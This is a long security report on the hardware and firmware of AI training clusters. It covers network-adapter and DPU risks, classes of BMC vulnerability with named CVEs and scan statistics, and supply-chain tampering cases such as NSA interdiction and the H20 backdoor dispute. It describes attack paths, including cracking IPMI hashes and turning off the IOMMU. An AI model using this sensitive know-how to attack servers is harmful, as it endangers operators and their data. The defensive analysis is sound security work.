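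Researchers had demonstrated the danger on ordinary network cards by 2010. In 2008 Arrigo Triulzi described modified card firmware that worked together with code on a graphics card in the same machine, out of reach of the host's operating system. In 2010 Loïc Duflot, Yves-Alexis Perez and colleagues at the French agency ANSSI used a flaw in the remote management firmware of certain Broadcom cards to run their own code on the card from across the network and then take over the host. *Can You Still Trust Your Network Card?* describes the attack. Later that year Guillaume Delugré reverse-engineered a Broadcom card and replaced its firmware with a modified version, which the card accepted without a cryptographic signature.

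Current adapters for AI clusters check firmware signatures, so Delugré's method would not work on them unchanged. Signature checks do not prevent attacks like the one by Duflot and colleagues, which exploited a flaw in the approved firmware already running and did not require replacing the stored firmware.

The main defence is the IOMMU, which checks each device's reads and writes against a table that the operating system sets up for that device. It blocks access to any address that isn't in the table. If the table lists only the adapter's packet buffers, a malicious adapter could reach those buffers but not the encryption keys stored elsewhere.

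How much this helps depends on which memory the table includes. It has to include the memory that the adapter uses for its work, which in a training run holds the values the GPUs exchange. For virtual machines, operators often give a device access to all of a machine's memory. Moore warns that such mappings expose the memory of guest systems to a BMC on the same bus, and an adapter with the same mapping would have the same access.

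The host's firmware settings also determine whether the IOMMU is on. In slides for a second version of the talk, at the hacker conference DEF CON, Moore outlines ways for a compromised BMC with an older Aspeed chip to make a Supermicro host start with its IOMMU off. An intruder in the BMC could therefore remove the protection against another controller. For the newer AST2600, the slides list a different channel through which the BMC can write to the host's memory but not read it. The work on Aspeed's chips was still in progress, according to the slides.

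When a network adapter in an AI cluster reads a GPU's memory directly, the shortest path runs through a PCIe switch and bypasses the IOMMU. Operators can force this traffic through the IOMMU, but according to Nvidia's guidance for NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, the longer route can slow transfers considerably or even make them hang. Operators of training clusters therefore have a strong reason to leave the shorter path open, even though a malicious adapter could do the most damage on these machines.

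Memory encryption can protect data when the IOMMU does not. In the confidential computing systems that Gu and colleagues studied, the processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that devices do not have. The virtual machine encrypts data for a device before placing it in a shared buffer, so a hostile adapter that read the buffer would get only ciphertext. On the researchers' server with eight H100s, a protected virtual machine could use only one GPU at a time, too few for large-scale training. Newer systems can combine several. The design also does not protect against attacks on availability, so whoever controls the host can still stop the work.

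### DPUs as a trusted layer

The processor cores of a BlueField-3 DPU run a Linux system separate from the host's. The card also has its own BMC, an external root of trust and adapter firmware much like that of a ConnectX.

All of these need updates. Nvidia lists separate version numbers for the BlueField-3's firmware and its BMC, with three long-term support releases between October 2025 and February 2026. The long-term support branch receives fixes for up to three years, which would suit a state that wanted to examine firmware before installing it. Updates can also fail halfway. Nvidia's notes on the BlueField BMC software list a known issue in which a change to the root of trust may make the DPU hang and reset during installation. The BMC, the root of trust and the adapter then all keep their old code. An operator with thousands of cards would have to check each one afterwards.

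BlueField cards check the system images they receive. According to Nvidia's list of fixed bugs, if a corrupted or unauthenticated image arrived through the BMC, the card stopped the installation and kept its recovery path locked. A copying error could therefore have the same effect as an attack. Nvidia fixed this in a version from August 2025.

Cloud companies came to use such cards when renting out whole servers. The customer, or tenant, has administrator rights on the host, so the provider cannot rely on the host's software to keep that tenant out of other tenants' traffic. The provider puts the network rules on the DPU instead. All the host's traffic passes through the card, and the tenant has no login there. Nvidia's change log for the BMC software (2026) lists settings that let the provider limit what the host may do to the card.

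This protects the provider from the tenant but requires the tenant to trust the card completely. Software on a DPU can read and change unencrypted traffic. It can also present virtual disks and network cards to the host, which uses them as if they were real. Whoever controls the DPU is therefore in a stronger position than an intruder on the host, and security software on the host cannot inspect the DPU.

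A state that runs its own cluster is both provider and tenant. It gains a firewall in every node that keeps working after an intruder has taken over the host. But the firewall depends on adapter firmware and a root of trust from Nvidia, which also supplies the GPUs. It could help against a thief who had broken into the host, but would help much less if Nvidia's own firmware were hostile.

The card's BMC is another component the state has to trust. Nvidia's bug list mentions components with names from OpenBMC, and Moore counts Nvidia among the companies that build on that project. In the 2026 talks, Moore charts attack steps for seven platforms, including BlueField-3, from a first session without a password to running code on the host. The chart has a category for steps that the researchers did not establish, so BlueField's inclusion does not show that any attack on it worked. runZero's *Lights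 Out BMC Research*, the public notice from Moore's company, lists eight affected product families, including OpenBMC but not BlueField. Some of the OpenBMC flaws may also affect Nvidia's version, but the notice does not establish that.

### Security bulletins from 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's own bulletins provide firmer evidence of weaknesses in these devices. In September 2025 the company published fixes for BlueField, ConnectX, its switch software, and its DGX and HGX server platforms. According to heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities*, the most dangerous flaw was in BlueField and could let an attacker manipulate data, among other things. Nobody had reported attacks by then. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) passed the warning on to organisations in the country, which is importing large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's separate *Security Bulletin* (2025) covered the two management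 controllers in a DGX or HGX node, the BMC and the HMC.

Two flaws from July 2026 were more serious, each with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The first affected the command interface of ConnectX and BlueField devices. Such an adapter can present itself as many smaller ones, called virtual functions, so that each virtual machine on a server gets its own. The adapter's firmware is meant to confine each machine to its own virtual function. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that a local user with access to one virtual function may be able to run code on the device. A tenant who did so would control hardware that carries other tenants' traffic.

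The other flaw was in Virtio-Net, the BlueField-3 software that presents a virtual network card to the host. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that an attacker could write chosen data to unintended places in memory and possibly run code. Tanzania's national response team, TZ-CERT, told users in *TZCERT-SU-26-3665 (NVIDIA Security Update)* (2026) to install the fixes from Nvidia's bulletins of 28 July. Nvidia had earlier fixed a flaw in the card's BMC that allowed code execution over the network, though only for an attacker who already had high privileges, according to its *Security Bulletin* (2024).

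The best-documented GPU flaws are in host software. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* covers a 2026 bulletin listing 14 flaws in the display drivers, the worst rated 8.8. These flaws are not in the GSP, but the driver package includes GSP firmware, so a customer who installs the repaired driver also installs a new closed firmware image.

Fixes for adapters can be slow to reach the owner and may come from more than one supplier. Nvidia disclosed the BlueField flaw in early September 2025. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026), which covers that flaw and others in Nvidia's networking products, first appeared almost six months later, on 26 February 2026, though Dell may have shipped some of the repaired firmware earlier. In that advisory, Dell directs customers to Nvidia for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 updates, which it does not supply itself. Dell's *DSA-2026-121*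 (2026), published the following week, does the same for another flaw but offers new firmware for ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8. The owner of a Dell server with both BlueField and ConnectX cards therefore has to follow both suppliers' bulletins to keep its network hardware up to date.

### Who can inspect each part

In the table, "closed" means that the supplier does not publish the source code. Outsiders can often still obtain the compiled firmware and study it.

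| Device | Open | Closed | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Kernel driver on the host | Firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2; most of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software | Driver source, the GSP image as a binary, exchanges between driver and GPU |
| AMD GPU | Kernel driver on the host | GPU firmware | Driver source, firmware files as binaries |
| ConnectX adapter | Linux driver on the host | Adapter firmware | Driver source, firmware updates as binaries, traffic on the cable |
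| BlueField's Linux system | Linux itself and many standard programs | Parts of Nvidia's software kit for the card | The running system, if the owner has a login |
| BlueField's adapter and root of trust | Linux driver for the adapter | Firmware of both | Driver source, firmware updates as binaries |
| BlueField's BMC | The OpenBMC project it draws on | Parts of the finished image | Public OpenBMC source, the image as a binary |

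Nvidia and AMD can read everything in their own rows, and could show the closed source to a customer under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else has to infer what the closed parts do. Gu and colleagues had the skills and an open driver to do this for the H100. They traced six kinds of data transfer between the GPU and a protected virtual machine. They found that Nvidia encrypted the contents of requests on the path to the GSP but left some of the metadata readable. An attacker on the host could follow which requests were under way, and might be able to repeat or reorder them. They could not reach a conclusion about transfers that CUDA itself handles, because that software is closed on the host's side as well.

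The team also read through the 16 megabytes of address space that an H100 exposes to the host for its control registers, the small memory locations that hold a chip's settings. About 333,000 locations returned a value in normal mode, and 1,042 still did in confidential computing mode. Nvidia publishes no full description of these registers, so the researchers could not tell what most of the 1,042 were for. They asked Nvidia to explain why each was necessary.

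## Published vulnerability classes in BMC software

Anyone who wants to use a BMC over the network must first get past its login. Researchers have published ways to do this for more than a decade, and most of these methods rely on one of six kinds of mistake. A vendor can usually fix an error in its own code with an update, but a weakness that the IPMI standard requires is harder to remove because every product that follows the standard has it.

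### Weaknesses that the IPMI standard requires

In 2013 the security researcher Dan Farmer published several faults in IPMI 2.0, the last major version of the protocol. In the most persistent one, the BMC responds to a login attempt by sending a hash computed from the account's password before the client has authenticated. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2013-4786*, an attacker can collect this hash and guess the password offline. These guesses don't register as failed logins on the BMC, so they don't trigger an account lockout.

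IPMI's authentication design also weakens how a BMC stores passwords. An ordinary system stores only a one-way hash, which nobody can turn back into the password. A BMC with IPMI needs the password itself to compute its reply, so according to Moore it stores every IPMI password in recoverable form. In 2014 Zach Wikholm showed that some Supermicro controllers disclosed their stored passwords. Farmer's *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* reports that spot checks then found many vulnerable machines.

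Farmer also criticised two optional modes. One lets in anybody who knows a valid username, and the other accepts a login with no username. Owners can disable both modes, but the only way to stop the hash reply is to disable IPMI.

The US government issued an alert in July 2013. A few months later, Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013) counted more than 35,000 Supermicro IPMI interfaces on the public internet. The weakness was still common in 2026, when Moore found 40,634 public hosts that answered IPMI. Of these, 24,129 gave out a password hash, 7,614 accepted a login without an identity, and 697 completed a session with no password. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports that a May scan by the security company Lava got almost the same number of hashes, 24,650 from 36,872 controllers.

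The risk from a leaked hash depends on the strength of the password. Lava matched common passwords to 2,340 of the responses for named accounts, according to BTW Media. HPE gives each iLO its own factory password, printed on a label, but some of these passwords are only eight digits long, and one GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. Moore found 694 iLO controllers in service at 84 organisations that still had their factory password. Only six of them were on the public internet. Nearly all of the 694 were iLO4s, and only one iLO5 in the sample still had its factory password.

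No patch can remove the hash reply while IPMI stays on. Moore's first recommendation is to disable IPMI wherever the server allows it and use Redfish alone. An owner who needs IPMI can still make guessing impractical with a random password of 16 letters and digits, which has about 5 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Each BMC needs a different password, because otherwise one stolen password would give access to every BMC in the cluster.

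### Errors in the login logic

An IPMI login takes several messages. The BMC has to track which stage each login has reached, which account it belongs to and whether the client has proved that it knows the password. If the firmware gets any of this wrong, it can open a session without that proof.

Google's security researchers found such an error in OpenBMC's IPMI service in 2021. It could give administrator rights to an outsider, and it received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Moore counts it as the only flaw in this layer published between Farmer's work and the 2026 research, which found several more. In three separate codebases, for example, the BMC and the administrator's computer agreed to authenticate and encrypt their messages, but the BMC still accepted messages with neither protection. An attacker could then add commands to an administrator's session.

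An attacker can take over a session more easily when its number is predictable. In 2024, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, collected vendors' statements on weak IPMI sessions. In 2026, Moore still found predictable or fixed session numbers on 20,071 public hosts.

Newer web interfaces also have logic errors. In 2026 Cisco disclosed one, with a severity score of 9.8, in the password-change function of its BMC, the Integrated Management Controller. According to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, a remote attacker without an account could change any user's password, including an administrator's. A strong password doesn't help because the attacker can replace it, so the vendor has to add the missing check in an update.

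### Trusting requests that seem to come from the host

Many BMCs offer Redfish over a private link inside the server, so that software on the host can manage the machine. Some firmware accepts requests on this link without a login, on the assumption that only the host can send them. This firmware therefore needs a reliable way to tell host requests from network requests.

AMI's MegaRAC has twice had a flaw in how it identifies the host. In July 2023 Eclypsium disclosed that MegaRAC relied on information in the request itself, which the sender could forge. Eclypsium later found that AMI's patch had fixed this flaw but that MegaRAC now had a very similar one, with much the same effect. It published the second flaw, CVE-2024-54085, on 11 March 2025.

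Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* places the second flaw where several internal components interact, but does not establish whether the first repair was incomplete or a change elsewhere undid it. In either case, the firmware still relied on a label that the sender could influence. A sounder design would identify the link by the physical or virtual interface that receives the request.

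The researchers created a new administrator account without any credentials on an HPE Cray XD670, a server with eight Nvidia GPUs, while it was running the latest firmware HPE had released. Such an account can use all the BMC's powers over its server. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could also send commands to other BMCs on the same management network and keep whole groups of servers restarting, with operators unable to stop it.

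The evidence for which products had the flaw varies by brand. Eclypsium tested the HPE server physically and in emulation, tested an Asus server only in emulation, and found the flaw in an ASRock Rack product by reading the code. Lenovo published its own advisory. Many more companies use AMI's BMC software, and SecurityWeek puts the number of devices in the millions, but a company's use of the software does not show that all its models had the flaw. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also lists nine products from NetApp, a storage company that few buyers would connect with AMI.

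AMI corrected the flaw in MegaRAC versions 12.7 and 13.5, but owners could install the fix only after their server's manufacturer had built it into its firmware for that model. They also had to take the server out of service to install it. AMI, HPE and Lenovo had issued advisories by the time Eclypsium published its account, but customers of other manufacturers had to wait for one or ask the manufacturer.

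Very large buyers depend on the same chain. In January 2024, Microsoft told CERT/CC that it would use AMI's patch for a different flaw in AMI's code, because Microsoft's own BMC software is built on AMI's. A state with a few thousand servers would probably have less influence on the timetable than Microsoft, but it could write a maximum delay for security updates into the purchase contract.

In March 2025 Eclypsium knew of no attacks using CVE-2024-54085. On 24 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded that the flaw was being actively exploited, that an attacker could automate the exploitation and that the flaw's technical impact was total, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025). The next day CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product. No BMC flaw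 had appeared in the catalogue before, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

The public record contains little else. Eclypsium's account of CISA's listing names no attacker or victim, and it mentions state-backed groups only as parties that would want such access. CISA's policy is to list a flaw only on reliable evidence of exploitation, so someone very probably used this one. It is unknown how many servers they reached or whether any belonged to an AI cluster.

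Criminals had attacked BMCs well before the catalogue covered them. Moore cites the 2018 JungleSec ransomware, whose operators got in through BMCs, and the iLOBleed implant.

Estimates of how many MegaRAC systems were open to attack from the internet also vary. Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 in March 2025. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110, but this count was based on certificates that AMI seemed to have issued and may have included patched systems. Both numbers are small compared with the millions of devices with AMI's code, most of which an attacker could reach only from inside an organisation.

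### Keys and passwords shared across a product line

A manufacturer saves effort by putting the same password or secret key into every unit. Anyone who extracts it from one unit, or from a firmware file on the manufacturer's website, can use it against all of them.

In December 2022, Eclypsium reported that AMI's MegaRAC contained default credentials for a remote command shell with full privileges. An intruder who knew them could log in without an exploit, and the owner might not have known that the account existed.

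Default passwords for the ordinary administrator account are more familiar because manufacturers print them in manuals. Moore confirmed the factory default on 1,442 Dell controllers and 1,138 with AMI or ASRock firmware. These counts include only devices where the researchers observed that exact password, so the true numbers are higher.

Secret keys are harder for an owner to find. Moore counted 13,669 devices whose private key was published in a firmware image. A device uses such a key to prove its identity, so an attacker with a copy could impersonate the BMC and collect an administrator's password. AMI's public firmware contained a certificate authority's private key, which an attacker could use to issue new login certificates. Huawei's openUBMC ships with a shared key that gives full administrator rights, and resetting the password does not change the key.

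The security of stored BMC passwords depends partly on where the encryption key is kept. Supermicro compiled one key into its firmware, so anyone with the public firmware file can decrypt the password database from any controller of that family. OpenBMC uses a separate key on each unit but stores it next to the data it protects. Lenovo's XCC keeps its key in a secure chip on the board, and a thief who defeated that chip would get only one server's passwords.

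Changing the password solves only part of the problem. Manufacturers have to generate separate keys for each unit, either in the factory or at first boot. Owners can replace default certificates themselves and should do so before connecting a new node to the management network.

### Memory errors before login

BMC software is largely written in C, a language that lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. If an attacker can trigger this error, the extra data may overwrite data that controls what the program does next. The error is most dangerous in code that handles login attempts, because that code has to accept input from users who haven't been authenticated.

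Nvidia's security researchers found such an error in AMI's firmware in the same study in which they took over the host. Alex Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki presented the work at the DEF CON conference in 2023. They had no source code, so they reconstructed the program's behaviour from a firmware image. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

While preparing a log entry, the login code copied unchecked input into a fixed-size buffer. The team used this to run its own code on the BMC without an account. According to NVIDIA, the exploit was not difficult because the firmware lacked protections that have been standard elsewhere for years. The firmware did not prevent programs from running data as code, place programs at unpredictable memory locations, or detect when an overflow had damaged adjacent memory.

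The study also shows how minor flaws combine. The BMC still had the password-hash weakness from 2013, which requires a valid username, and small differences in its response time let the team work out the usernames. One internal interface exposed the user database, where the firmware had stored the encrypted passwords with their decryption keys. Another let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running service.

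Nvidia gave AMI detailed reports, and AMI produced patches and coordinated their release with its customers. Nvidia also registered the flaws itself so that its customers could act before the formal process ended. This is evidence for states that a buyer with enough skill can find serious flaws in closed firmware and get them fixed. But Nvidia is an unusual buyer, and even it had to wait for AMI to change the code.

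Old controllers remain a problem. In 2026 Moore demonstrated a memory error in the remote-login service of HPE's iLO4 that let an attacker recover the factory password without logging in. iLO4 also lacks the protections that Nvidia's team found missing in AMI's firmware. Such protections make the underlying errors much harder to exploit but do not remove them. Rewriting the exposed services in a language that prevents these errors would be a more lasting fix, but would take far longer.

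### Command injection in web and Redfish interfaces

A BMC's web server often carries out a request by assembling a line of text and passing it to another program. In a command injection, the attacker enters text that the second program interprets as an instruction. This usually gives someone with limited rights full control of the BMC's operating system.

In December 2022, Eclypsium reported a flaw in MegaRAC that allowed code execution through Redfish. It reported another in July 2023, together with the first of the two host-trust flaws. Only administrators could exploit the second code-execution flaw on its own, but the host-trust flaw let anybody on the management network exploit it. Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever* describes the combined effect as remote code execution without a login, by an attacker who could reach the Redfish interface or had already taken over the host.

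Moore lists five injection flaws from the 2026 research, in products from several vendors. Exploiting one requires an administrator account, another requires an operator account, and two require any login. The fifth requires no login and gives an attacker full control of the device. The known defenses against this class of flaw are to pass user input to other programs as data, never as part of a command, and to run the web server with few privileges.

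These flaws complicate the advice to turn off IPMI. Moore's internet scan found Redfish on 84,765 hosts, about twice as many as IPMI. A cluster that uses only Redfish avoids the faults built into the IPMI standard but still depends on the quality of each vendor's web code.

### runZero's survey of 2026

Most of the cases so far involve only one product each. Moore's company, runZero, which sells network-scanning software, studied products across the market. It first searched firmware for flaws, then estimated how many devices in use had them.

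For the first stage, the team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and searched them for errors with help from AI models. It then tried to refute each lead. It ran some of the firmware in emulators and tested nine physical servers, covering five models from two vendors. The team confirmed 123 findings in firmware from 31 vendors and rated nine critical, 14 high, and 100 medium, low or informational. It also wrote up 396 experiments that failed.

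The total of 123 includes flaws in power units and serial console servers from companies such as Eaton and Lantronix, as well as in BMCs. Most of the flaws require a valid login to exploit. Only four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, gave administrator rights to an attacker with no credentials. The physical tests covered two vendors, so many of the other findings rest on emulation or on reading the code.

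In the second stage, the team scanned public addresses that an internet search engine had linked to management devices and compared them with an anonymised sample from corporate networks. The slides use several slightly different populations. The figures below refer to 125,430 public devices and 130,448 internal ones.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Open without a credential, through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
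| Open without a credential, with the new findings included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The second row counts flaws that runZero had just found, but the devices had them all along, so the difference from the first row does not mean that the devices became less secure. Anyone who had found the flaws earlier could have used them, and an owner who had installed every patch would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The rates in the first two rows exclude devices that only gave out a password hash, because an attacker would still have to guess the password.

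The public and internal columns are not directly comparable because Moore left decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers, in the public denominator. Decoys made up 22 percent of the hosts that answered the public scan, and the internal sample contained none. Of the 125,430 public devices, 82,455 were BMCs. If all the open devices were BMCs, the public rate for BMCs alone would be about 35 percent, higher than the internal rate.

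Moore suspects that internet-exposed systems also show a survivor bias, because attackers quickly find the easiest targets, which then do not stay online for long. That would explain why known flaws were four times as common on internal networks. It would also explain the smaller gap for new flaws, which attackers had not yet used widely.

Moore's slides for DEF CON give different totals, with a rise from 8 to 21 percent on the internet and from 12 to 30 percent internally. That count includes default and weak passwords, which should raise every figure, yet its final internet figure is lower than the table's, so the two counts must differ in other ways too. In both counts, roughly a fifth to a third of the devices were open to someone who knew the new flaws.

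### The OpenBMC flaws of 2026

Flaws in OpenBMC matter for AI clusters because Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and several large cloud companies build on it. On 15 September 2026, runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let an attacker bypass authentication and gain higher privileges. Google had found a flaw of the same class in 2021, which received the maximum severity score and drew attention to that service. Errors of this kind still remained there five years later, even though anyone can read OpenBMC's source code.

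In February 2026 a researcher who uses the name binreaper (2026) reported several flaws in OpenBMC's web server to the project, and published an account in May. Some let a client bypass limits on the size of a request, and one could crash the server. The most serious affected logins that use a certificate instead of a password. In one non-default mode, the server compared names so loosely that a certificate belonging to an unrelated organisation could be enough to log in. Several large operators use this mode, according to binreaper.

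IBM, which uses OpenBMC in its Power servers, published a bulletin about another web interface flaw that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. IBM gave it a severity score of 6.5 and fixed it in firmware version FW1110.30.

IBM's customers can install a specific version that fixes IBM's flaw, but in early December 2026 runZero's general notice still named no fixed versions for the flaws runZero had found itself. runZero said technical details would follow as disclosure with each vendor concluded, and advised owners to watch for advisories and restrict access in the meantime. Moore had also omitted the section on classes of flaws from the published slides of the DEF CON talk, to give vendors time to catch up.

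Even a finished fix in the public OpenBMC code would reach a server only after the server's vendor had added it to its own version. Eclypsium counted more than 900 copies of the project on GitHub in early 2025, with contributions from 72 companies, and notes that this variety makes it hard to tell which versions a given flaw affects. The owner of a mixed cluster would have to ask every supplier whether its build contains the flaw and which release fixes it. AMI at least knows who its customers are, but OpenBMC has no such list of the companies using its code.

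### Whether isolation from the internet is enough

The public scan counts are largely irrelevant to well-run AI clusters, which keep their BMCs on a separate management network that attackers on the internet cannot reach. None of the scans measured AI clusters as a group, and a competent state project's BMCs should not appear in them.

Lava did, however, find two modern Supermicro servers belonging to a GPU provider among the exposed controllers, and worked out their factory passwords from the leaked hashes. According to BTW Media, the researchers did not log in or name the provider, which later corrected the exposure. Two servers are too few to estimate how often GPU providers make this mistake.

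The bigger weakness of relying on an isolated management network is that an attacker may already be inside the cluster. Software on the host could also exploit the MegaRAC flaws, so an intruder on one training node could have attacked that node's BMC without entering the management network from outside. From there the intruder might have reached other BMCs. Eclypsium's severity score for CVE-2024-54085 drops only from 10.0 to 9.6 when the attacker has to be on a neighbouring network.

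Attackers can also reach BMCs through management software. Cloud operators use OpenStack's Ironic to install and assign physical servers, and it must be able to reach their BMCs. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw through which a user with permission to deploy a node could make Ironic send commands of the user's choosing to that node's BMC. Separating the management network from the internet would not stop these commands, because they came from a program with authorized access to the BMC. OpenStack released corrected versions in July 2026.

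runZero's internal sample suggests what such an intruder might find. Almost half of those devices gave out a password hash, and three in ten were open without a credential once the new flaws were known. Corporate networks contain many old servers, including iLO4 machines that no AI cluster would buy today, so the rates for a new cluster are probably lower. Nobody has published a comparable survey of AI clusters.

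Isolation is still worthwhile because it keeps out attackers who cannot first get into a node, an administrator's computer or the management software. It does much less against a foreign intelligence service, which can spend months gaining that access. Moore recommends giving each BMC its own virtual network where the equipment allows, so that a compromised controller cannot contact other BMCs. Moore also recommends turning off the channel through which the host can reconfigure its BMC. An operator would have to automate both measures on a rack with 71 or more controllers.

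## Deliberate tampering and what governments have asked of suppliers

The flaws found in AMI's, Nvidia's and OpenBMC's firmware were mistakes, as far as anyone has shown. A state that imports its nodes also has to consider that someone might deliberately put hostile code or hardware in them. Intelligence services have done this to other equipment. Since 2025, the American and Chinese governments have argued publicly about what Nvidia's chips can and should be able to do.

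### Who could put hostile code in a node

| What goes wrong | Who could cause it | Does a valid firmware signature rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaw in approved firmware | A programmer or chip designer, by mistake; anyone who finds the flaw can use it | No |
| Backdoor in the design | The chip designer, the firmware's author or an insider at either; a government that recruits or compels them | No |
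| Implant added in transit | Anyone who handles the machine between factory and data centre, such as a spy agency, a shipper or a reseller | Usually, if the root of trust is intact, but it does not reveal an added chip |
| Malicious update signed later | The supplier, a government that compels it, or a thief with its signing key | No |

An accidental flaw and a backdoor can look identical in the code. A careful saboteur would leave out one check in the login routine, as a programmer might by mistake. MegaRAC had nearly the same host-trust flaw twice, and although nothing suggests that AMI intended either one, the code alone could not prove that they were accidental. Intent still matters after a flaw is found, because a dishonest supplier can replace it with another instead of just repairing it.

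The best-documented supplier backdoor was in cipher machines. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer, in 1970 and rigged its products so that they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines over the years.

Attackers have also spread malicious code through signed updates. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had inserted code into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network software. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the altered software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A government might instead order a supplier to sign altered software. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the lock on one iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another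 way in, so the courts never settled whether such an order is lawful.

A state that inspects its nodes on delivery might find an implant added in transit and, with much more work, a backdoor, but it cannot detect tampering in updates that the supplier writes later.

### The NSA's catalogue and the opened parcels

In December 2013, *Shopping for Spy Gear*, by Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker in Der Spiegel, described a leaked catalogue of about 50 pages. A division of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had compiled it for the agency's operators, and some pages dated from 2008. It offered implants for the start-up firmware of Dell PowerEdge and HP ProLiant servers, for hard drives, and for firewalls and routers from Cisco, Juniper and Huawei. Der Spiegel found nothing in the documents to suggest that the manufacturers had helped the NSA or known about the implants. Dell said it did not work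 with any government to compromise its products.

Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014) published a 2010 NSA document that described one way to deliver such implants, called interdiction. The agency intercepted network equipment on its way to a target, took it to a secret location, installed an implant, repacked the box and sent it on. One photograph shows people opening a carton with Cisco's logo on it. According to the document, one implant first contacted the NSA after several months, so a customer who monitored new equipment for only a few weeks would have missed that contact.

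This evidence is strong because the documents came from inside the agency and the US government did not call them forgeries. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky also published an analysis of a sample of a closely related tool, malware that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen brands, including some in the catalogue. Cisco took interdiction seriously enough to complain to President Obama, and later offered to ship equipment for sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them.

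The documents describe attacks on selected shipments, and none of them mentions an AI cluster. Opening all 1,389 racks of a 100,000-GPU cluster would be slow and hard to hide, but a spy might need to alter only one node on the management network to reach other BMCs. A replacement part is also easier to intercept than a rack. To limit this risk, a buyer can send its own staff to watch the packing, seal the crates, or buy some spares anonymously. These precautions do not help against a backdoor already in the product when it leaves the factory.

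### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese military agents had worked through subcontractors in China to place a tiny extra chip on Supermicro server boards during manufacture. The boards had allegedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to the article, the chip was connected to the BMC, which would have given it a path to the network and the host. Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources.

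Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware specialist quoted by name in the article, later said he had described to the reporters how such an implant could work in theory and was uneasy to see the same details presented as fact. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who tested boards and reported in December 2018 that they had found no malicious hardware.

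Bloomberg did not retract the story. In February 2021 the same reporters published *The Long Hack*, which drew on accounts from more than 50 people. It described tampered start-up code on Pentagon servers in 2010, as well as the added chips. It also cited named former officials who said they had been briefed on such findings. Supermicro called the article a collection of inaccurate allegations and said no government agency had ever told it of such a problem.

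The alleged implant is technically feasible. At the end of 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that altered a Supermicro BMC's firmware as the BMC loaded it from its memory chip. But nobody has publicly shown a board with the alleged chip on it, or released an X-ray image or firmware copy from one. If the chips had reached 30 companies, many engineers would have had the boards and a strong reason to look for the chips. A narrower operation is harder to rule out, since the victims could have given the few altered boards to investigators who kept them secret. The reports remain unproven, and the broad version from 2018 is probably wrong in important respects.

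Both cases involve servers older than the current generation and changes to individual machines or boards. The dispute over Nvidia's H20 was about whether the company had built a means of control into every chip it sold.

### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. Days later, on 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some foreign-made chips might contain deliberate backdoors, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same week, proposed exploring "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips.

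On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It did not say that anybody had found a backdoor in an H20. Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control.

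The summons itself carried no penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Nvidia. A formal security review was the larger threat. The regulator began reviewing the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later, after which operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products.

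On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply under the title *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A kill switch is a hidden means of disabling a device remotely. Reber argued that one would help hackers, because whoever discovered it could use it too, and distinguished it from features the owner chooses to turn on, such as phone tracking. On the same day, a senior US official said there was discussion of software or physical changes that could make chips easier to track, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

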